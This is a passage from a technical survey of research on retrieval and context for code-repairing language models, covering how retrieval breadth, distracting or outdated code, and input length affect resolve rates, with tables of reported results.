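One-shot retrieval did badly here, but the embedding model was small and simple, and a stronger one would probably have narrowed the gap. The five general coding agents (Codex, mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, OpenHands and AweAgent) all found about two-thirds of the core files but only 14% to 19% of the core lines. Line recall stayed low when the language model was changed, ranging from 5% to 19% for mini-SWE-agent across six models.

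Despite this low recall, the repairing models resolved 41% to 50% of the issues with less than a fifth of the core lines, compared with 60% when they had practically all of those lines. A few hundred well-chosen lines were enough to fix most of the issues that these models could fix at all.

CoSIL, a research system that searches step by step through a graph of the code, matched the oracle almost exactly. It also returned much more code, very roughly 2,000 lines compared with 400 for Claude Code, judging by the averages in the table. It could do this because the benchmark limited each searcher to five regions but let the regions be long. The extra code does not explain all of CoSIL's lead in recall, because its first 500 lines already covered 41% of the core, more than twice as much as any of the general agents.

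OrcaLoca's result is harder to explain. OrcaLoca found about as little relevant code as TF-IDF, but the models resolved 45% of the issues with its results and 26% with TF-IDF's. Almost none of the regions OrcaLoca returned were irrelevant, so it must often have returned very little. A model given almost no code may rely on what it learned in training about a well-known project, which could explain the high rate.

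Zhang and colleagues also calculated how closely each search score tracks the resolve rate across all the searchers. The share of returned lines that at least one successful run had read correlated with the resolve rate at 0.95, compared with 0.62 for total line recall. Recall within the first 100 lines best predicted the searchers' ranking by resolve rate. Much of the 0.95 correlation reflects the gap between agents and one-shot retrieval, and as with ContextBench's comparison of models, a correlation cannot show what causes the fixes.

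### Taking core code away

To test for a cause, Zhang and colleagues gave the repairing model 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the core regions and nothing else. In a second version, they replaced the missing core regions with randomly chosen regions from the same repository to keep the context at its full size. GPT-5.4 and the weaker GPT-5.4-mini each attempted 150 easier and 150 harder issues.

On the easier issues, success stayed low until the models had half of the core regions, then jumped as that share rose from 50% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fix usually depends on several pieces of code at once. To see how this produces a jump, suppose the core has four regions and the fix needs two particular ones. A random half of the core contains both one time in six, while a random three-quarters contains both one time in two. In the greeting program, a model given `greeting` and `find_user`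 but not `guest_name` can identify why the page crashes but cannot write the developers' fix.

The agents' results can be reconciled with this threshold, even though the agents covered less than a fifth of the core lines. They selected lines from about half of the core regions and chose those lines for their relevance to the issue, whereas the experiment removed whole regions, apparently without regard to which ones mattered most.

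Success on the easier issues was also lower with 25% of the core than with none of it, especially for GPT-5.4, but this drop disappeared on the harder issues. Memory is again a plausible reason, since a model with no code has to rely on what it knows of the project, while a model with one fragment tries to build its fix around that fragment. Scores without any context may therefore be inflated on famous projects.

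The amount of core code made much less difference on the harder issues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these issues exceed the model's ability, so better context cannot help much. Some may instead lack a clear requirement, which reproduction tests provided in Li and colleagues' oracle experiments.

The random code did little harm when the model had at least 75% of the core code. It did the most harm when the model had none, lowering success by 7 to 9 points. This is weaker evidence that extra code is harmless than it seems. At 100% there is no gap to fill with random code, so the two versions of the experiment are identical. The claim therefore rests on the 75% setting, where only about a quarter of the regions were irrelevant. Random code is also easy to recognise as irrelevant, unlike code that resembles the right answer.

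The Decoder turned these results into advice for future agents: "Filter less, read more." That suits an agent with room for more code, but under a fixed limit, each additional file displaces something else.

### Twelve chunks from twelve files, or from five

*The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) studies a model that receives exactly 12 chunks of code. The retriever merges embeddings, keyword matches and a code graph into one ranking. By default, it takes at most one chunk from each file. This became the default because it raised the rate of finding the right file from 0.666 to 0.817 on a retrieval test. Giving every slot to a new file helps because a second chunk from a file already in the context cannot improve that score.

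With the setting on, the 12 chunks came from 12 files. With it off, they came from about five. Each chunk had about 120 tokens, perhaps a dozen lines. The model saw the issue and the chunks, had no tools, and had to write the complete change in a single reply. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified:

| | One chunk per file | Several chunks per file |
|---|---|---|
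| A file that the fix edits is in the context | 87.8% | 80.6% |
| A line that the fix edits is in the context | 21.0% | 35.6% |
| Issues resolved | 39.2% | 46.8% |

The search that returned one chunk per file was better at finding files but led to fewer fixes. The model resolved 73 issues only with several chunks per file and 35 only with one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0003). Run-to-run noise probably doesn't explain it, because several chunks per file still led by 6.4 points, down from 7.6, when Adkins and Trapaidze repeated the comparison.

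In 60 of those 73 issues, both contexts contained the right file, so the model mostly benefited from seeing more of it. In the overflow example, a single chunk of `stats.py` might include the comment about overflow but leave out the line that squares the numbers.

With one chunk per file, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 15% of the issues when the context lacked the right file, 37% when it included the file but none of the lines to be edited, and 68% when it included all of those lines. Some of this increase may arise because issues that are easy to locate are also easy to fix. The 15% is surprising because the model had to quote the existing code exactly to replace it, and it had probably memorized some of these files in training. Adkins and Trapaidze checked whether memorization also explains the advantage of several chunks over one, and found no sign that the advantage was larger in more popular projects.

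Another possible explanation is that the retriever keeps the wrong chunk of each file, such as the one with a function's name and description instead of its body. Adkins and Trapaidze tested this with a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, by replacing the top-ranked chunk of each file with a random one from the same file. The resolve rate fell from 6.6% to 3.0%, so the retriever's ranking within each file was useful. Keeping several chunks per file raised the rate from 6.6% to 12.4%, so one chunk was not enough.

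Adkins and Trapaidze found that giving Qwen3.6-27B more code barely helped when every chunk came from a different file. With one chunk per file, the model resolved 43 of 499 issues when given 4 chunks and 44 when given 40. With several chunks per file, it resolved 67 issues with 4 chunks and 90 with 40.

### Attempts times quality

A model that has to answer in one reply sometimes produces no usable change at all. A better context could therefore help in two ways, by leading to more attempts or by making the attempts better. The resolve rate $R$ is the product of the attempt rate $A$ and the success rate among attempts $Q$:

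$$R = A \cdot Q$$

If $A$ and $Q$ are the values with one chunk per file, and $\Delta$ marks the change when the setting is switched off, then

$$\Delta R = Q\,\Delta A + A\,\Delta Q + \Delta A\,\Delta Q$$

The first term is the gain from more attempts at the old quality, the second is the gain from better quality at the old number of attempts, and the third comes from the two changes together.

GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 86.0% of the issues with one chunk per file and 86.8% with several. Its success rate among attempts was 0.392 / 0.860 = 0.4558 with one chunk and 0.468 / 0.868 = 0.5392 with several. The extra attempts therefore raised the overall success rate by 0.4558 × 0.008 = 0.004, or 0.4 points, and the higher success rate among attempts raised it by 0.860 × 0.0834 = 0.072, or 7.2 points. The table shows the same calculation for two further comparisons, with all gains in percentage points.

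| Model and retriever | Total gain | From more attempts | From better quality | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, merged ranking | 7.6 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, embeddings only | 5.7 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, merged ranking | 6.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek's attempt rate rose by 6.2 points, from 54.1% to 60.3%, and its resolve rate rose by the same amount, from 13.0% to 19.2%. The additional attempts explain only about a quarter of the gain in resolve rate. With one chunk per file, 24% of DeepSeek's attempts succeeded, and multiplying that rate by the 6.2 points of additional attempts gives 1.5 points of additional fixes.

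However, the evidence that DeepSeek's attempts themselves improved is weak. On the 196 issues it attempted with both contexts, the difference was not significant (p = 0.49). The same check was significant for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Qwen3.6-27B, which rose from 9.2% to 12.8% in a test that Adkins and Trapaidze had preregistered.

### Where the advantage disappears

With BM25 as the retriever, the result reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 37.2% of the issues with one chunk per file and 34.0% with several. Several chunks from one file help only if the retriever can pick the right file and the right parts of it, and the additional chunks that BM25 picked seldom contained the code to be changed. They raised the share of edited lines in the context only from 5.9% to 8.8%, while the merged ranking had raised it from 9.0% to 17.9%.

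Showing one chunk per file or several made no clear difference to an agent that could open files. Claude Sonnet 5 started with the same 12 chunks from the merged ranking but could read any file over up to ten turns. It resolved 65.9% with one chunk per file and 64.5% with several, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was large enough to detect a gap of 4.5 points, well below the 7.6 points that GPT-5.6 Sol had shown. The comparison between the two is imperfect because the model changed along with the set-up. But which piece of a file the agent sees first matters much less if it can open the file and read the rest.

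Adkins and Trapaidze also tested two models on SWE-PolyBench, a collection of issues in Java, JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. Several chunks per file scored 2.6 points higher over 617 pairs of attempts, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.056). The test could reliably detect only differences of about 3.6 points or more, so there may still be a small real effect. Language does not seem to explain the weaker result, because GPT-5.6 Sol did no better with several chunks per file on the benchmark's Python issues either.

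The advantage was clearest for fixes to a single file, at 6.9 points on average. For fixes to several files it was 2.2 points and not significant. Since 86% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified touch only one file, that benchmark favours depth over breadth.

Finally, with several chunks per file, the model saw more of the right file but also fewer wrong files, and Adkins and Trapaidze acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. These contexts were also about 5% longer on average, but the advantage persisted in the 179 issues where they were shorter, so length alone does not explain it.

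### When a wider search helps

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Fragments to Paths*, found the opposite on the same benchmark. Their system, DeepDiscovery, tries to recover everything a task involves, including configuration files and tests, and adding it to a coding agent raised the resolve rate from 70.4% to 78.6%. It works in three steps:

1. It chooses eight likely starting points in the repository, based on words, meaning, naming patterns and type of file.
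2. It follows links from these starting points. Some are explicit, such as calls and imports. Others are implicit, such as a configuration entry that determines which class the program uses. At each step it takes the link with the best ratio of estimated benefit to cost, and it stops when the best ratio is too low or the budget runs out.
3. It describes most of the selected items briefly and includes the full text only where the agent will probably need it, for example because the code is likely to change.

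The agent resolved 393 of the 500 issues with DeepDiscovery and 352 without it, using the same model, prompts and tools. Seventeen of the additional fixes were in Django and six in xarray, a data-analysis library. Matplotlib, pylint, seaborn and flask showed no gain. He and colleagues note that the gains came mainly in projects whose issues more often involve several files. This fits the weak advantage that Adkins and Trapaidze saw for depth in such fixes.

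Adkins and Trapaidze reconcile the two results by the difference in token budgets. Their 12 chunks totaled about 1,500 tokens, while they estimate DeepDiscovery's budget at tens or hundreds of thousands. The search for context accounts for little of that, averaging fewer than 9,000 tokens per task in tests on Alibaba's own code.

The more important difference is probably what the model can do after the search. An agent can open any file that the overview mentions, so a broad but shallow overview only adds a step. DeepDiscovery also supplies the full text of the code most likely to change, which gives more detail than one chunk per file.

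The 8.2 points may not all come from finding more files. He and colleagues acknowledge that their system, DeepDiscovery, also changes how the agent receives the information. They measured file recovery on 27 medium-sized tasks and 40 larger ones from Alibaba. On the medium-sized tasks, Claude Code found every relevant file in 88.9% of attempts alone and 92.6% with DeepDiscovery, a difference of one task in 27. Across six coding agents, the gain on the larger tasks ranged from 1.6 to 9.2 points. In all these tests, roughly nine out of ten files the agents selected were irrelevant, with or without DeepDiscovery.

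### One example or five

Retrieval can also supply examples of finished work instead of code that the task depends on. In *When More Retrieval Hurts*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small language models write code review comments. Their system looks up past reviews that fit the new code and adds one, three or five of them to the prompt, without the code those reviews were about.

Each comment's BLEU-4 score measures how many words and short phrases the comment shares with what the human reviewer wrote. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on two collections of reviews, one covering nine programming languages and the other only Java.

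| Past reviews in the prompt | Nine languages | Java |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | 5.12 |
| Random choice | 11.29 | 10.88 |
| Best match | 12.32 | 12.96 |
| Best three | 11.76 | 11.74 |
| Best five | 10.81 | 10.80 |

One well-matched review more than doubled the score, but each increase beyond one lowered it. With five reviews, the model did slightly worse than with a random choice. Meng and colleagues think that several reviews steer the model in different directions because they differ in style and in what they criticise.

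Most of the benefit came from having any example review at all. A randomly chosen one achieved 84% of the best gain on the nine-language collection and 73% on the Java one. Without an example, the model tended to describe what the code does, and one real review is enough to teach it to write short criticisms instead. This change of style raises BLEU-4, but BLEU-4 doesn't measure whether a comment identifies a real fault, so these scores are weak evidence of how many examples would help a model reason about the code.

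## When extra context distracts

Extra text can lower a model's accuracy even when the context contains everything the task needs. "Too much context" can mean a long prompt, or one containing code that is unrelated, similar but wrong, or out of date. Researchers have studied these four problems separately, but only some of the experiments used code.

| Problem | In the greeting program | Main test material |
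|---|---|---|
| Length | `greeting` and `find_user` with pages of blank space between them | Arithmetic, exam questions and short Python functions |
| Unrelated code | The code that resizes profile pictures | Java and COBOL projects |
| Near-miss code | `find_admin`, which looks like `find_user` but never returns `None` | Encyclopedia passages |
| Outdated code | Last year's `find_user`, which created a guest account for unknown users | Functions from Python libraries |

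### Length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems that models usually solve and inserted filler between the facts and the question. The problems were school arithmetic, multiple-choice exam questions, sums of listed variables, and the Python functions in HumanEval. The filler was first a collection of essays and then blank space.

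The study also checked whether the models could still find the facts by asking them to repeat each problem word for word. With irrelevant text bringing the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B repeated 970 of 1,000 exam questions exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Padding the input with blank space generally reduced accuracy less than padding it with essays. With blank space bringing the input to 30,000 tokens, both Llama and Mistral 7B still lost at least 7% on every task, and Llama lost 48% on the sums.

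In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly repeated that x2 equals 100, but then answered that x3 could not be worked out because x2 was unknown.

In a further test, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not read it, but kept the question just as far from the facts. The table shows the percentage of Python functions the models wrote correctly.

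| Model | Filler | None | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Masked | 57.3 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Masked | 34.8 | 26.3 | 24.4 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o | Blank space | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Blank space | 86.0 | 75.0 | 83.5 | 84.2 |

The commercial models lost much less than the small ones. Gemini did worst at the shortest length, so its losses do not seem to grow steadily with length.

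Blank space and masked text may also be less neutral than they seem. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, and asked small models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of this filler, but only about 50% of the time when Liu masked the filler. Masking creates its own problem because it leaves a long gap in the token numbering, a kind of gap that doesn't occur in training.

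Liu also tested this model on exam questions with about 4,000 tokens of filler added. It scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space. Some of the loss Du and colleagues measured therefore probably came from the strangeness of the input. But their essays were ordinary text and lowered scores even more than blank space did, so strangeness cannot be the whole explanation.

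How much extra context hurts seems to depend on the task. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) surrounded the passage that answers a question with a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. When the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 87.0% on Natural Questions, where one passage is enough, and from 86.5% to 70.0% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts.

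*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) also found that added text hurts performance more on HotpotQA than on a simpler reading test, and offers a rough explanation. When a task requires several facts, the chance of success is the product of the chances of using each one correctly. If a longer input lowers the chance for a single fact from 0.95 to 0.85, the chance of success on a task that needs four facts falls from 0.81 to 0.52. Analysing code often requires several facts at once, so it is probably closer to HotpotQA than to looking up a secret code.

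If the input's length lowers accuracy, shortening it should help. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only those facts. On arithmetic problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### Unrelated code

Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, asked questions about large amounts of Java and COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks and government agencies still use. The 114 Java questions concern four well-known projects, including Elasticsearch and Kafka. Models answered the same questions with between 32,000 and about a million tokens of code in the context. They either chose from four options or wrote their own answer, which another model graded. The table gives the accuracies in percent, first with options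 and then for the model's own answers:

| Tokens of code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 84.2 / 71.9 | 78.1 / 64.0 | 81.6 / 77.2 | 85.1 / 70.2 |
| 64k | 85.1 / 70.2 | 81.6 / 57.9 | 89.5 / 74.6 | 82.5 / 64.9 |
| 128k | 86.0 / 70.2 | 79.0 / 73.7 | 82.5 / 78.1 | 67.5 / 57.9 |
| 256k | 87.7 / 78.1 | 79.0 / 61.4 | – | – |
| 512k | 82.5 / 71.1 | 78.1 / 55.3 | – | – |
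| 1,024k | 80.7 / 69.3 | 78.1 / 53.5 | – | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about three points when the code grew 32-fold, and GPT-4o lost nothing up to its limit. Mistral Small lost 12 to 18 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. With 114 questions, differences of a few points may be chance, but Mistral's decline is too large and regular to be chance. The model therefore mattered more than the amount of code. A longer context may also have included more useful code, which would hide some of the harm.

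The COBOL questions concern a public program that calculates Medicare payments and a private IBM system. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were:

| Code and answer type | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, options | 98.4 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Medicare, own answer | 62.3 | 70.4 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 32.0 |
| IBM, options | 73.1 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| IBM, own answer | 50.0 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 52.6 |

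Maharaj and colleagues divided the COBOL questions among the context lengths, so each length has different questions. They attribute the rise from 73.1% to 93.7% to good use of long contexts, but easier questions at the longer lengths would have the same effect. The fall to 32.0% on the Medicare code could likewise come from harder questions.

A more controlled test used Java and COBOL contexts that contained the needed code and added one irrelevant snippet at the start, middle or end. The results show little sign that the snippet hurt performance, although Maharaj and colleagues describe the models as brittle when irrelevant information is present. With 128,000 tokens of Java, Llama 3.1 405B chose the right option 76% to 78% of the time across the three positions, compared with 76% in the ordinary test. Smaller models' scores changed more, but they sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The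 added snippet was also a very small change, because the context already consisted mostly of irrelevant code.

Unrelated code can be more distracting when it contains a word the model is searching for. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested agents on repositories whose code had been altered without changing what it does. In one run, Claude Opus searched for a keyword from the issue, and several unused strings containing it misled the model.

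### Near-miss material

Gao and colleagues measured the harm from misleading text by varying its share of the context while keeping the total length fixed. Each context contained one passage with the answer. The misleading passages, or hard distractors, came from Wikipedia. BM25 ranked them highly for the question, but they did not contain the answer. The rest of the context was the filler about grass and sky. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent with 128,000 tokens of context, on four collections of 200 questions each.

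| Share of hard distractors | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 70.0 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 60.0 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 51.0 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 47.5 |
| 40% | 66.0 | 82.0 | 75.5 | 46.5 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 48.0 |

On Natural Questions, replacing the first 10% of the filler lowered the score by 14.5 points, out of a total drop of 25. On HotpotQA, the first 10% accounted for the entire drop.

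Each passage had 100 to 150 tokens, so a context of 128,000 tokens held about a thousand passages, and roughly a hundred were misleading when the share was 10%. With about ten misleading passages, accuracy on Natural Questions fell by only 1.5 points. With 4,000 tokens, where 10% is about three passages, accuracy did not fall. A dozen misleading chunks may therefore do less harm than the percentages suggest, at least when the model has to find a single fact.

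Gao and colleagues cut contexts from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, mainly by removing either hard distractors or random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount either way, so the gain came from the shorter input. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up just 3% of the remaining text.

Stronger models are vulnerable to distractors too. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added them to eleven tests of question answering, reasoning, tool use and behaviour such as social bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with a random document and 48.0 with a distractor written to resemble the question. The average is a harmonic mean, which a few low scores pull down sharply. Distractors of this last kind lowered the score from 84.0 to 33.0 on one test of questions that require several documents, but only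 from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

Some synthetic tests show a far steeper decline, but only because the added context makes the right answer impossible to identify. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) hid a secret code among 50 other sentences. A small Gemma model always found it when the other sentences were unrelated. Accuracy fell to 67% when one of them stated a different code in exactly the same words, and to 33% when two did. No reader could have known which code was right, and guessing would have given 50% and 33%.

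The same objection applies to Liu's strongest result. Across five models, accuracy was 25% to 52% when another statement gave the river a different code, but 97% to 100% when the other statements had the same form and were about other things. This difference shows the effect of contradiction rather than resemblance.

Ghaffari and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which each question had one correct answer. The context contained 300 records about fictional characters, such as "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y", and the model had to find the right character's castle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other records were unrelated. When all the records had the same form, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Claude's result is based on only 36 answers, four of which were wrong.

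None of these near-miss tests used code, but *ExecRetrieval* (2026) shows what the equivalent for code might look like. Its distractors are copies of a correct function with one small bug, such as swapped arguments, a wrong comparison or a loop that stops one step early. It tests whether a search ranks the working version first, not whether a model that sees both would be misled. The closest evidence on that question comes from Gu and colleagues, who found that success fell when they added similar functions alongside the code the task needed.

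### Outdated code

Outdated code is a near miss that was once correct. It can enter the context through a stale index, an old copy of the documentation or an earlier step in an agent's session. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle it. They collected 17 cases from five Python libraries in which a developer had changed the arguments of a helper function. The model had to complete a short piece of code that calls the helper. Its prompt contained the current version of the helper, the version from just before the change, both or neither, with no hint of which was current.

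| Retrieved code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, old call | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, correct | GPT-4.1 mini, old call | GPT-4.1 mini, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Old version | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| None | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 |

When the prompt contained both the old and current code, Qwen wrote the old call in 4 of 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 5 of 17, whichever version came first. Including the current code thus prevented most of the errors, but not all.

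The models almost always failed to produce the correct call, whether they were given outdated code for the helper or none at all. Without the helper's code, they wrote calls that matched neither version, while the outdated code led them to write plausible calls that would have worked before the change. A human reviewer might find these plausible errors harder to notice.

Weng and colleagues sorted the 28 old calls into three types:

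- In 22 cases, the model left out an argument that the current version requires. For example, it called `chop_cells` with two arguments instead of three.
- In 5 cases, it kept an argument that the developers had removed.
- In 1 case, it wrote its own copy of the old helper and then called that.

The difference between old and current code is statistically significant for both models despite the small number of cases (p < 0.001). The experiment shows how models can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they fail in practice. Weng and colleagues instructed the models to use the retrieved code, and in earlier trials strong models ignored misleading code when the task named the intended version. They also checked the calls against fixed patterns instead of running them, so they may have misjudged a few unusual but valid answers.

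### How attention could explain distraction

When a language model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The larger a token's share, the more it contributes to the result. The conversion, called softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. If one relevant item scores $g$ higher than each of $N$ equal competitors, its share is

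$$\frac{e^g}{e^g+N}$$

The following numbers are only an illustration:

| Competitors | $g$ | $N$ | Share of the relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated items | 5 | 100 | 148.4 / 248.4 = 0.60 |
| Many more unrelated items | 5 | 1,000 | 148.4 / 1,148.4 = 0.13 |
| Near misses | 1 | 10 | 2.7 / 12.7 = 0.21 |

Ten near misses take more attention from the relevant item than a hundred unrelated items do. Enough unrelated items can also draw much of the attention away from it, so the same formula can account for some of the harm from longer contexts.

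A model computes these shares separately in hundreds of units called attention heads. Gao and colleagues measured the scores in the Llama 3.1 8B heads most responsible for finding relevant text. The passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 higher than the filler but only 2 to 3 higher than the hard distractors. Hard distractors scored 5.83 higher than filler on average, so each of their tokens received about $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ times as much attention as a filler token. When hard distractors make up 10% of the text, they already receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors and filler combined, so adding more of them changes little.

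This explains the general shape of the accuracy curve but not its exact values. With a ratio of 340, the first 1% of hard distractors should cut the relevant passage's share of attention by more than three-quarters, yet accuracy on Natural Questions fell by only 1.5 points. Liu's measurements of Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest a reason. Performance barely fell until the relevant statement's share of attention dropped to about 0.35, and then it fell steeply.

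Across 126,473 trials with five models, Liu found that the attention left on the relevant statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost. Length explained only 2% to 8%. But when the context contained no contradictory statement, attention explained only 2% to 10%. Liu did not alter the attention, so these correlations cannot show that attention caused the errors.

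Ghaffari and colleagues analyzed the idea mathematically. If the competitors' scores vary at random, the highest tends to rise with their number $N$, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so the relevant item must outscore them by an ever larger margin. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed scores, but their own measurements in Gemma contradict that assumption. The predicted maximum was still close to the measured one for 20 sentences (2.45 against 2.31) and 100 sentences (3.04 against 3.02), but far too low for 50 (2.80 against 4.18).

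The most direct evidence comes from *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), which counteracted the dilution by multiplying attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With 64,000 tokens, this raised success at finding a single hidden fact from 1% to 100%, and at finding one among several similar facts from 0% to 83%. Success at following a chain of variable assignments, the task most like reading code, rose only from 0% to 21%. Without the adjustment, the model's success rate on that task was just 17% even with 16,000 tokens, so dilution was not its main difficulty.

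Gao and colleagues tried a simpler adjustment, sharpening the attention of an already trained Llama model by the same amount at every length, but this lowered its accuracy at every proportion of distractors. They think the model had learned to work with the original setting, so such a change may need to be made during training.

### Attention heads that respond to irrelevant text

Irrelevant text can interfere even when it is short and offers no competing answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different sentences before the phrase "The capital of Germany is". "Computers are useful" lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered it by 2.6. But "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score by 1.8, because it shows what kind of answer to give. Similar text can therefore help if it serves as an example instead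 of a rival answer.

Kukreja and colleagues looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and also contributed less to the correct answer, which they call intrusion heads. These heads drew less support for "Berlin" from the question, as one would expect if the extra sentence diverted some of their attention. The irrelevant words did not directly reduce support for "Berlin".

They then prevented about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added context. Across four open models and four tests of mathematics and question answering, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors and preserved most of the benefit of helpful context. Blocking twenty heads, including some used to read helpful text, recovered only 31%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the heads changed the answers. But none of the tests used code, and the method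 requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services do not offer.

### Unrelated code when the needed code is present

SWE-Explore found that random code did little harm once a model had most of the core code. This is mostly consistent with the evidence that irrelevant text distracts models, because random code rarely resembles the right answer and so should attract little attention. The models were also much stronger than the small ones to which long inputs did the most harm. In Maharaj and colleagues' Java results, the better models also coped well with hundreds of thousands of tokens of mostly irrelevant code.

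Having the needed code in the context gives less protection against code that competes with it. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, similar functions made the results worse even though the context already contained every function that the solution calls. In the experiment on outdated code, about a quarter of the answers used the old call although the current version was in the prompt.

Retrieval makes competing code more likely because keyword and embedding searches both choose chunks that resemble the query. The wrong chunks they return tend to look similar to the right ones, and Gao and colleagues used BM25 to find their hard distractors. Tests with randomly chosen code therefore probably underestimate the harm from a real retriever's mistakes. On the other hand, the models in the experiments on similar and outdated code had only one attempt at each answer. An agent can run its code,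 which would usually expose a missing argument immediately but might not expose a subtler error that no test covers.

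## Deciding what to leave out

A system that retrieves code can skip retrieval when the model doesn't need it, drop some of the chunks a search returns, or delete lines from the files an agent opens. Each option saves tokens and may also keep out distractors that would have lowered accuracy.

### Skipping retrieval

Retrieval often makes no difference to code completion. In *REPOFORMER*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) had four models fill gaps in Python files, with and without chunks from the rest of the repository. When the gap was a function call, retrieval improved the completion in 20% of cases or fewer, made it worse in about 20%, and changed nothing in more than 60%.

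Those figures are based on edit similarity, which measures how closely the characters of a completion match the original, so some of the changes may not matter. Harm was rarer when the models wrote whole functions and tests checked the result. With retrieval, StarCoder, the best of the four models, passed the tests on 53 functions that it had failed without retrieval, and failed on 16 that it had passed. The results for the other 386 functions stayed the same.

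Wu and colleagues trained models to judge for themselves whether they need retrieval:

1. They cut passages out of thousands of Python repositories and retrieved chunks for each gap.
2. A small model, StarCoderBase-1B, filled each gap with and without the chunks.
3. They labelled a gap as needing retrieval if the chunks brought the completion closer to the original.
4. They trained models on about 360,000 of these examples, both to predict the label from the surrounding code and to fill the gap.

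The trained model estimates the probability that retrieval will help, and the system searches only if that probability exceeds a threshold. When completing missing function calls, the smallest model searched in 61% of cases and ran 28% faster than when it always searched, while its edit similarity rose from 72.0 to 72.7. With a stricter rule, it searched in only 18% of cases and ran 69% faster, but its edit similarity fell to 71.0.

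Skipping retrieval mainly saved time. On longer passages, the trained model scored 69.97 when it chose whether to retrieve and 69.95 when it always retrieved. The original StarCoderBase-1B scored 63.73 when it always retrieved, so the improvement of about six points came from the training.

A system may also need to recognise when the repository does not contain the answer. Qin and Xie tested this with 50 real issues that the projects' maintainers had traced to an outside library, an external service or a user's mistake, plus 32 issues paired with the wrong repository. Returning nothing when the retriever's confidence score was below a threshold seemed to help on the two groups combined, but it brought no improvement on the 50 real issues alone.

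A likely reason is that the score measures how well the code matches the query. Few files match an issue from a different project. But if the homepage in the greeting program crashes because the database server is down, a search based on the bug report will still give `show_homepage` and `greeting` high scores.

### Dropping chunks that do harm

A system that retrieves chunks can still discard some of them. The ideal filter would keep a chunk only if it makes the correct answer more likely, which researchers can measure when they know the answer. In *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed the log-likelihood of the correct completion (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it), first with only the current file in the context and then with one retrieved chunk added. They called a chunk positive if it improved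 the log-likelihood by more than 10%, negative if it worsened it by more than 5%, and neutral otherwise.

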